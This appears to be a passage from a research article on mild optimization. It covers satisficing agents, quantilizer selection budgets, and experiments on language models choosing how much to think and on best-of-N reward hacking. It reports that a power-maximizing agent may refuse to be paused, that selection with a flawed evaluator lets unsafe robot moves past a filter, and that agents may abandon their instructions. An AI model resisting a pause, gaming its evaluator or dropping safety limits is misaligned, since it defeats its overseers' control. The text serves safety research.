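| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the target is three apples. The agent then proceeds in four steps.

1. It gives each choice a target of its own, the number in that choice's range that is closest to 3. This is 3 for walking, 3 for public transport and 0 for staying at home.
2. It picks one choice whose target is no higher than 3 and one whose target is no lower. The designer decides how it picks them.
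3. It chooses between these two at random, with odds that make the average of their targets exactly 3.
4. It acts, sees what happens, and moves its target to the same relative position in the new range.

If the agent takes public transport, its target of 3 is halfway between 2 and 4. When it reaches the market, it therefore aims halfway between 3 and 6, at 4.5, and tosses a coin to decide whether to buy three apples or six. Counting failed trips, it brings home 2/3 × 4.5 = 3 apples on average. If it walks, its target is at the bottom of the range, so it always buys three.

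The researchers prove that this procedure meets any target within the reachable range if the agent's model of the world is correct. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend it to several quantities at once. For example, a shopper could aim for ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each.

The agent finds the highest averages in the table by maximizing. It works backward from the end of the task, assuming that it will make the best choice at every point. It finds the lowest averages by assuming the worst choices. A car painter that planned this way would work out the factory scheme and learn that its chance of success can be as high as 0.9999. The agent doesn't have to carry out the maximizing plan, but that plan's next step is always among the options it can use to balance a choice that falls short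 of the target.

This maximization is convenient but not essential, because the proof by Dima and colleagues works with any reference policies whose results surround the target. The painter could use "do nothing", which has no chance of producing a pink car, and an ordinary trip to the body shop, which has a 0.97 chance. It could then aim for a 0.95 chance without finding the best plan. But someone has to supply a good enough plan first, and the agent can't aim higher than that plan achieves. Dima and colleagues find their reference policies by repeatedly maximizing in different directions, and in their experiments the number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities.

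On small problems there is no regress, because the planner doesn't choose what to compute. It goes through every combination of situation, action and result, which takes time proportional to their number. An agent in the real world would have far too many combinations for this, so it would have to decide which ones to examine, and none of the project's guarantees cover that decision.

A target for the average also permits extreme actions. SatisfIA's researchers imagine an agent asked to return the global temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could achieve the right average by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, much as a doubly bounded satisficer can dilute an extreme plan. The researchers avoid this by having the agent pick intermediate actions at each step. Many policies meet the same target, so they can also have the agent favor safe ones.

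Their attempts show that a sensible measure of safety can easily go wrong when an agent minimizes it. In one example, the agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat at most six a day. If it keeps its remaining target as far as possible from the limits of what it can still reach, it harvests the maximum of six on each of the first two days. If it instead keeps each day's harvest moderate, it does nothing for four days and then has to harvest two, six and six. The researchers conclude that the agent should treat such measures as soft preferences and choose partly at random, with safer actions more likely.

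Randomness doesn't remove every unwanted incentive, though. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes an agent that softly maximizes a measure of how much power people have. According to the paper, such an agent may refuse to let people pause it when refusing raises the measure.

The SatisfIA project notes that an agent might cause others to maximize on its behalf, and that a rule against this is beyond the project's present scope. An agent could give its helpers targets too, and Dima and colleagues expect large systems to delegate subtasks this way. However, the algorithm does not require it.

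The agent meets its target on average but may miss it on any given occasion, which can make it less useful. In another of the project's examples, an agent wants one apple in total and can buy at most one on each of two days. If it tosses a coin each day to decide whether to buy, it gets exactly one apple only half the time.

### A budget for selection

A quantilizer limits selection directly, and a designer can extend the limit to the choice of thoughts. Suppose the car painter first picks at random from the top quarter of its plan generators, then picks at random from the top tenth of the chosen generator's plans. Let B(g) be the probability of generator g in the base distribution, G(x) the probability that g produces plan x, and M(x) the probability of x when the agent selects at neither level. Then M(x) is the sum of B(g) × G(x) over all generators.

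probability of picking generator g ≤ 4 × B(g)

probability of then picking plan x ≤ 10 × G(x)

P(x) ≤ sum of 4 × B(g) × 10 × G(x) = 40 × M(x)

The factors for the two levels multiply, so no plan becomes more than 40 times as likely, and the selection strength is at most 5.3 bits. When the metalevel picked the single best of 1,024 generators, the factor was 10,240. If a random plan has an expected harm of 0.00001, the expected harm of the chosen plan is now at most 0.0004, instead of about 0.1.

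The same reasoning covers any number of levels. Bits add when factors multiply, so even an endless series of levels has a finite limit if the bits have a finite total. For example, the designer can allow 4 bits for choosing a plan, 2 for choosing a generator, 1 for choosing how to choose a generator, and half the previous level's bits at each later level, for a total of 8.

| Level | Bits allowed | Fraction of options kept | Total factor so far |
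|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.06 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 64 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 128 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 181 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 215 |
| All later levels | 0.25 in total | Approaches 1 | 256 |

The series adds up to 8 bits, a factor of 256. A real agent can't go through infinitely many levels, but it can stop after any of them and draw from the base distribution above that point, which takes no reasoning about what is best. Stopping after five levels loses a quarter of a bit.

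The limit depends on what fraction of the options each level keeps, not on how it ranks them. Even a level that ranked generators by how much harm they do would stay within its share. The designer can therefore rely on the limit without justifying the rankings at the upper levels. If those levels rank badly, the agent wastes part of its budget and paints cars less well. The regress is still a problem for the agent's usefulness, but it no longer threatens the limit on harm.

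That bound has to cover the whole run of thought. If the agent chooses what to think next 100 times and keeps the better half of the options each time, it uses 1 bit per choice, but a particular sequence of thoughts can become 2^100 (about 10^30) times as likely. To stay within 8 bits overall, the agent could keep the best 95 percent of options at each step, which would hardly guide its thinking, or it could use 1 bit on each of eight important choices and make the other 92 at random.

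The limit could be looser if each choice did separate harm. With 100 unrelated cars to paint, keeping the better half of the plans for each car would at most double the total expected harm. But a series of thoughts usually leads to one plan, and most of the harm comes from that plan. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and the need to share one budget among many choices may be part of the reason.

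A small budget is enough only if the base distribution is already competent. Suppose a plan takes 100 correct thoughts in a row. If the agent has an even chance of getting each one right without selection, its chance of getting them all right is 1 in 2^100, and 8 bits of selection make no practical difference. If it gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it succeeds on 37 percent of attempts, and about 1.4 bits could in principle raise this to near certainty. The same applies to actions. If people steering a robot with a joystick make coffee half the time, the best quarter of their attempts will nearly always produce coffee. Random motor commands would almost never make coffee, so an agent that started from those would need an enormous amount of selection.

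The base distribution also has to be safe enough that its risk of disaster stays acceptable when selection multiplies it. With a factor of 256, the designer can keep the chance of disaster below 1 percent only if unselected thinking leads to disaster less than once in 25,600 runs. This has to hold for the agent's whole way of thinking, including how it picks its topics. A record of the plans that human painters carry out would not be enough, because it leaves out the ideas they considered along the way.

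Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that a low average harm may not be enough either. He splits the true value of an action into the reward that the designer wrote down and an unstated part. If demonstrations by people have an average unstated value of at least −k, and no action's unstated value is above c, then

expected true value ≥ expected stated reward − k/q − (1/q − 1) × c

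The last term is needed because benefits can hide harms. Suppose half of the human painters' jobs each do 100 of unstated harm and the other half each bring 100 of unstated benefit. The average is 0, so k is 0 and the demonstrations look harmless. But the top half by stated reward could consist entirely of the harmful jobs, and an agent with q = 0.5 would then do 100 of unstated harm. If unstated benefits have no upper limit, the guarantee disappears. A designer should therefore measure harm without letting benefits cancel it.

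Carey also proves that no guarantee is possible for an action that never occurs in the demonstrations. The same is true of thoughts, since no finite factor can cover a thought whose base probability is zero. An agent that invents a new line of thought therefore exceeds the budget, and an agent forbidden to do so will miss some good ideas. A broader base distribution would include more of those ideas, but probably more harmful ones too.

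The risk from delegation depends on the base distribution in the same way. With a budget of 8 bits, the agent is at most 256 times as likely to build a maximizer as it would be without selection. If unselected thinking produces a maximizer in one run in a billion, the upper bound is about one in four million. If it does so in one run in 100, the bound is greater than 1 and therefore useless. The designer also has to count everything that follows from a plan when judging its harm, including the work of any helpers.

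In practice, an agent has only an approximation of its base distribution. Carey tested quantilizers that learned from recorded human play in three simulated tasks, each with a stated reward that a maximizer could exploit. For example, the reward for a jumping robot measured how far it leaned forward, and a maximizer learned to lean forward and fall over. By the true measure, the quantilizers did better than the maximizers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only with the jumping robot, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, which was the only task where Carey's guarantee applied in theory.

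Carey points out that his quantilizers learned from only a sample of human behavior and copied it imperfectly, and either error can break the guarantee. Small errors multiply over a long run of thought. If a model makes each thought in a harmful sequence of 100 thoughts 5 percent more likely than it should be, the whole sequence becomes about 130 times as likely as it should be, which amounts to 7 bits of unplanned selection, nearly as much as the entire budget.

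## Evidence from AI models that choose how much to think

A language model that reasons in text can stop and answer at any point, or keep writing. Developers have trained models to make this choice well, and some have built separate controllers to make it for them, so researchers can now test parts of the dispute about maximizing over thoughts on real systems. Nearly all of their experiments measure accuracy and the amount of computing. These experiments can show whether an agent that controls its own thinking searches less, and how a wider search affects the result. But few give a model any chance to choose an extreme plan, so they can't show whether an agent able to take over the paint factories would do so.

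### Putting a price on thinking

In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) adapted the value of computation to language models. They scored the reasoning a model writes before answering by how much it raised the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word). The model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each training question, and the researchers trained it on those that scored above the average for that question. Compared with an earlier method that rewards only correct answers, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 23 percent fewer tokens and an 8-billion-parameter one wrote 32 percent fewer. Accuracy rose slightly, from 47.4 to 50.1 percent for the smaller model and from 61.9 to 63.5 percent for the larger one.

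This score depends on the correct answer, which the researchers know but the model doesn't, and it applies to a whole piece of reasoning after the model has finished it. So the model learns habits that scored well. The method doesn't make the model estimate the value of its next thought, as Russell and Wefald's programs did, or give it the aim of saving computation.

*From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of later work, describes the general aim as maximizing performance minus λ times the amount of computation used. This has the same form as Kinniment's penalty on thinking, with λ setting how heavily computation is penalized.

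*Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to begin each response by choosing one of three modes: answer as fast as possible, reason briefly or reason at length. A correct answer earned up to 1.3 points in the fast mode and up to 1.2 in the brief mode, but both rewards shrank as the response got longer. In the long mode, a correct answer earned 1 point at any length. The fast mode therefore gave the highest reward for correct responses of up to about 800 tokens, and the long mode for those over about 3,000.

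On 500 competition math problems, the average response fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, while accuracy fell from 79.6 to 78.2 percent. The model used 76 percent fewer tokens on grade-school problems but only 12 percent fewer on the much harder AIME competition problems. Responses in the long mode, which had no length penalty, got longer during training. An agent trained this way might stop early when painting a car but still search for as long as it chooses when a task looks hard.

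An earlier attempt by the same researchers failed on a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Correct solutions were already short, and extra reasoning didn't correct the wrong ones, so the model had nothing to learn about when to think. It also wrote about 1,000 tokens whether it had chosen to reason briefly or at length. In the later version, the researchers marked an answer wrong if it came after 1,024 tokens in the fast mode or 3,000 in the brief one. A model's choice to think briefly is therefore poor evidence that it will do so, unless something enforces the limit.

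*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts the metalevel in a separate model. This 4-billion-parameter controller reads another model's reasoning as it appears. At paragraph breaks, it can let the reasoner continue or prompt it to be more concise, skip inessential steps or conclude. Training rewarded correct answers, and rewarded brevity only among correct ones. Across seven benchmarks in math, science and code, the controller cut the output of a 7-billion-parameter reasoner by 53.3 percent and raised its accuracy by 4.7 points. Without further training, it cut the output of a different, 14-billion-parameter model by 50.3 percent and raised its accuracy by 2.9 points.

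The rise in accuracy does not fit easily with the standard theory, in which extra thinking never makes decisions worse on average if the time and compute it uses are ignored. Language models sometimes reason from a correct answer to a wrong one, so stopping early can help even when time and compute do not matter. But none of the controller's four options lets it request more thinking or propose a new line of thought, so this metalevel could hardly have increased the search.

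Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, set a fixed token budget instead of a penalty for using tokens. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had to take three math problems in order, with a total of 1,024 or 512 tokens. Before each problem, it either predicted roughly how many tokens the solution would need or skipped the problem. In the last stage of training, it earned a point only if both the answer and the prediction were right.

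Training raised the model's average score from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3 when the harder problems came early and it had only 512 tokens. Placing the harder problems early instead of late lowered its score by 73 percent before training and by 14 percent afterwards. The predictions account for only part of the improvement. A version that the researchers trained on correct answers alone, without predictions, scored slightly higher with 1,024 tokens (1.19 against 1.12) but lower with 512 (0.68 against 0.93).

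### A controller that keeps searching

More metareasoning can also lead to more thinking. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent whose controller leaves all work on the task to a set of workers. In each cycle, the controller assesses what the workers have produced, proposes next steps, judges which one is worth the resources it would use, and sends that step to one or more workers. The paper compares this agent with a direct agent that has the same workers but picks each action in a single call to the underlying model. Both agents could stop at any time.

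In the longest test, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that the agent can run but not read. Each agent could make up to 1,200 calls. The direct agent used about 18 percent of them with GPT-5.5 as the underlying model. The metareasoning agent used between 89 and 101 percent, depending on the model (workers that had already started could run slightly over the limit). The table gives the percentage of hidden tests that the rebuilt programs passed.

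| Underlying model and type of control | Budget of 400 calls | Budget of 1,200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, direct | About 64 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.5, metareasoning | 64.1 | 71.5 |
| Opus 4.8, direct | 62.7 | 65.3 |
| Opus 4.8, metareasoning | 56.6 | 67.2 |

With the small budget, deliberation used up calls that the workers needed, and Opus 4.8 did clearly worse as a result. The metareasoning agent used the extra calls in the large budget productively. More calls alone were not enough, since the direct agent with Opus 4.8 roughly doubled its calls, from 376 to 768, and gained only 2.6 points.

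These results are compatible with those from models that are penalized for every token. The metareasoning agent incurs no penalty for another call until its budget runs out, and it has no second task to save calls for. The standard theory implies that such an agent should continue as long as another call might improve the result. On the three benchmarks that test reasoning, the instructions also tell the controller to continue by default and warn it about stopping too early.

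Kinniment seems to be right that a penalty on thinking makes an agent stop early, but the ability to reason about thinking doesn't by itself. Without that penalty, a better metalevel may search more, because it keeps finding things worth trying.

In these tests the extra search mostly helped, and none of the tasks offered a harmful shortcut that a more thorough agent might have found. But on chess problems the metareasoning agent did worse than the direct one, apparently because further checking led it to change answers that were already correct.

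### Dividing a budget among questions

An agent can choose the best line of thought only if it can judge which ones are worth pursuing. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* that reasoning models are bad at this by default. They gave seven models, ranging from one with 7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V4 Pro, exams of 5, 10 or 20 math questions. Each question showed its point value, and one token budget covered the whole exam. The models could answer the questions in any order and skip any of them.

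To score well, a model should favor questions that offer many points per token. A 12-point question that takes 2,000 tokens yields 6 points per thousand tokens, while a 3-point question that takes 6,000 yields only half a point. The models instead mostly started with the first question and worked down. The correlation between the order in which they worked and the order on the page averaged 0.68. Later questions got fewer tokens, and in 20-question exams DeepSeek-V4 Pro did substantial work on only 29 percent of the questions.

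Point values had almost no effect on how many tokens the models spent on a question. The correlation between the two was 0.00 in the shortest exams and 0.11 in the longest. In one set of 10-question exams, the models were no better than chance at picking the questions that offered the most points per token. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed to answer when it could spend up to 40,960 tokens on that question alone.

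Another test put the hardest questions first and gave them the fewest points. The two DeepSeek-V4 models still tended to work in order, and they scored 16 to 19 points lower on average than when the same questions came in the opposite order. Telling the models to plan their budget helped them spread it over more questions. The five smaller models did substantial work on 54 percent of the questions in a 20-question exam, up from 40 percent, but point values influenced how they divided the budget no more than before.

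A metalevel this crude is a weak maximizer. If models choose among plans in the same way, a model that had to paint a car would consider the body shop and the paint factories in whatever order they came up. Strong optimization over thoughts is therefore a less immediate danger, but this is because models lack skill, and Taylor et al. warned that lack of skill is not a lasting safeguard. Zhao and colleagues have already trained a much smaller model to ration its tokens, and Dahal and colleagues got GPT-5.5 to use a large budget well without retraining.

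### Picking the best of many answers

In best-of-N sampling, a simple form of search, a model writes N answers, an evaluator scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The selection strength is at most log₂ N bits, or 9 bits for 512 answers. The winner's score tends to be too high because of the optimizer's curse. Worse, the quality of the winner itself can fall as N grows.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and scored them with a reward model, a network trained to rate answers. On all three of their tests, accuracy peaked and then fell as the number of answers grew.

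They tried to correct this by penalizing unusual answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its predictions are poor on unusual answers, so they subtracted its error from the reward. They also tried ignoring the reward and keeping the answer with the lowest error, meaning the most typical one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

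| Test | Reward only, at the best N | Reward only, N = 512 | Reward minus penalty, N = 512 | Most typical answer, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Competition math (MATH-500) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On mixed reasoning, selecting by reward alone ended with almost no correct answers. The penalty recovered some of the lost accuracy, but on two tests the system would have done better without the reward model. The second network was trained only on grade-school math, so its success on other tasks is encouraging. The reward model was small, and a better one might stay reliable for longer.

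A quantilizer's guarantee would not have prevented these losses, because on the two harder tests wrong answers were already common before any selection.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that average true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. If the theorem is right, a developer who finds a peak knows that it is the only one.

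However, the theorem as they state it is too broad, because it allows true quality to depend on the measured score in any way, as long as it is bounded. Suppose that answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of measured score are good, that the top 0.1 percent are also good, and that all others are worthless. The chance that the highest-scoring answer is good is then

(0.9^N − 0.5^N) + (1 − 0.999^N)

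This is 0.40 for one answer, 0.61 for three, 0.07 for 30 and 0.63 for 1,000, so it changes direction twice. For best-of-N sampling, the result does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the measured score rises. A developer therefore needs to know something about the evaluator's errors before assuming there is only one peak.

Khalaf and colleagues also study softer selection. One method, soft best-of-N, picks among the N answers at random but favors those with higher scores, and a setting controls how strongly. In a test where the evaluator was wrong only about its top 5 percent of answers, the best setting improved average true quality by about 10 percent over always taking the top-scoring answer, once N reached around 50. When higher scores consistently went with lower quality, the best setting was to ignore the scores. To find the right setting, a developer needs a sample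 of answers with known true quality, which is hard to get when the worry is a harm that nobody has thought of.

A robotics experiment comes closest to testing mildness because it measures harm as well as success. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm carry out 60 tasks, such as placing an apple on a plate, while following safety rules about nearby obstacles and human hands. The model controlling the arm proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. An evaluator predicted each result and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers then deliberately added flaws to the evaluator, such as errors of about 10 centimeters in the positions of objects.

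| How the robot chose | Tasks completed safely | Attempts with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Only one proposal | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, accurate evaluator | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, flawed evaluators | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, selection by a flawed evaluator still helped slightly, although most of the safety benefit disappeared. In some tasks it did harm. In one group of tasks involving people, where the evaluator overestimated how strongly the arm would respond, violations rose from 10 to 18 percent as the number of proposals increased from 30 to 75. The researchers chose this group because it showed the effect clearly, and each percentage comes from only 50 attempts.

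They also tested an obvious safeguard, a filter that rejects every proposal the evaluator predicts to be unsafe. When there were errors in the objects' positions, the number of unsafe choices that got past this filter rose from 95 with 5 proposals to 161 with 75. A wider search finds more movements that look safe and score well but break a rule, and a filter can't catch them if it relies on the same mistaken predictions. This is good evidence that searching more can expose more of an evaluator's mistakes.

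Softer selection also helped here with the evaluator that overestimated the response, raising safe completion across all tasks from 47.8 to 52.2 percent and reducing violations from 9.5 to 7.2 percent. No single setting worked best for every kind of flaw. The evaluator's horizon was only five control steps, too short for any far-reaching plan.

In all three studies, people decided how many candidates to compare. If an agent chose that number itself and faced no penalty for extra candidates, it would have a reason to compare as many as possible unless it knew how unreliable its evaluator was. Turner's argument depends on the agent knowing this, and none of these experiments tested whether a model does.

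### Stepping back from a plan

Researchers have also begun to study the concern that an agent that learns to reconsider its plans will reconsider its instructions too. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* starts from the rule that an agent should reconsider any part of its plan if doing so now would change what it does next. Suppose the car painter is following the customer's instruction by driving to a body shop along a certain road. Under this rule, it should reconsider the route if the road is closed. If the rule has no exceptions, it should also reconsider the instruction whenever that would change its actions. An agent that behaves well only because it never examines its highest goals would then stop behaving well.

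The researchers looked for two components of this failure in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. One is a tendency to step back when the rule prescribes it. They gave each model quadratic equations that would not factor, and asked it to solve them by factoring and switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. At short intervals in the written solution, they asked the model whether it should switch methods. GPT-4 became more likely to recommend switching shortly before it switched, as the rule predicts. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern.

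The other ingredient is a willingness to revise one's own preferences. The researchers asked the models to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion and looked for circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. GPT-4 had fewer of these than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed one out, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not always do so. A third test, in which several models had to find the best of three slot machines, showed no obvious trend with capability.

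The results, which the researchers call very preliminary, are weak evidence about alignment. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and changes in the wording of a question affected the answers. A well-behaved assistant might also be expected to remove a contradiction among card preferences. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's greater consistency could mean either that it is approaching stable, obedient preferences or that later models will be harder to correct. No test let a model reconsider an instruction or a safety limit. A more direct experiment would train an agent to abandon failing approaches on long tasks, then check whether it also became more willing to abandon a limit that its developers had set.
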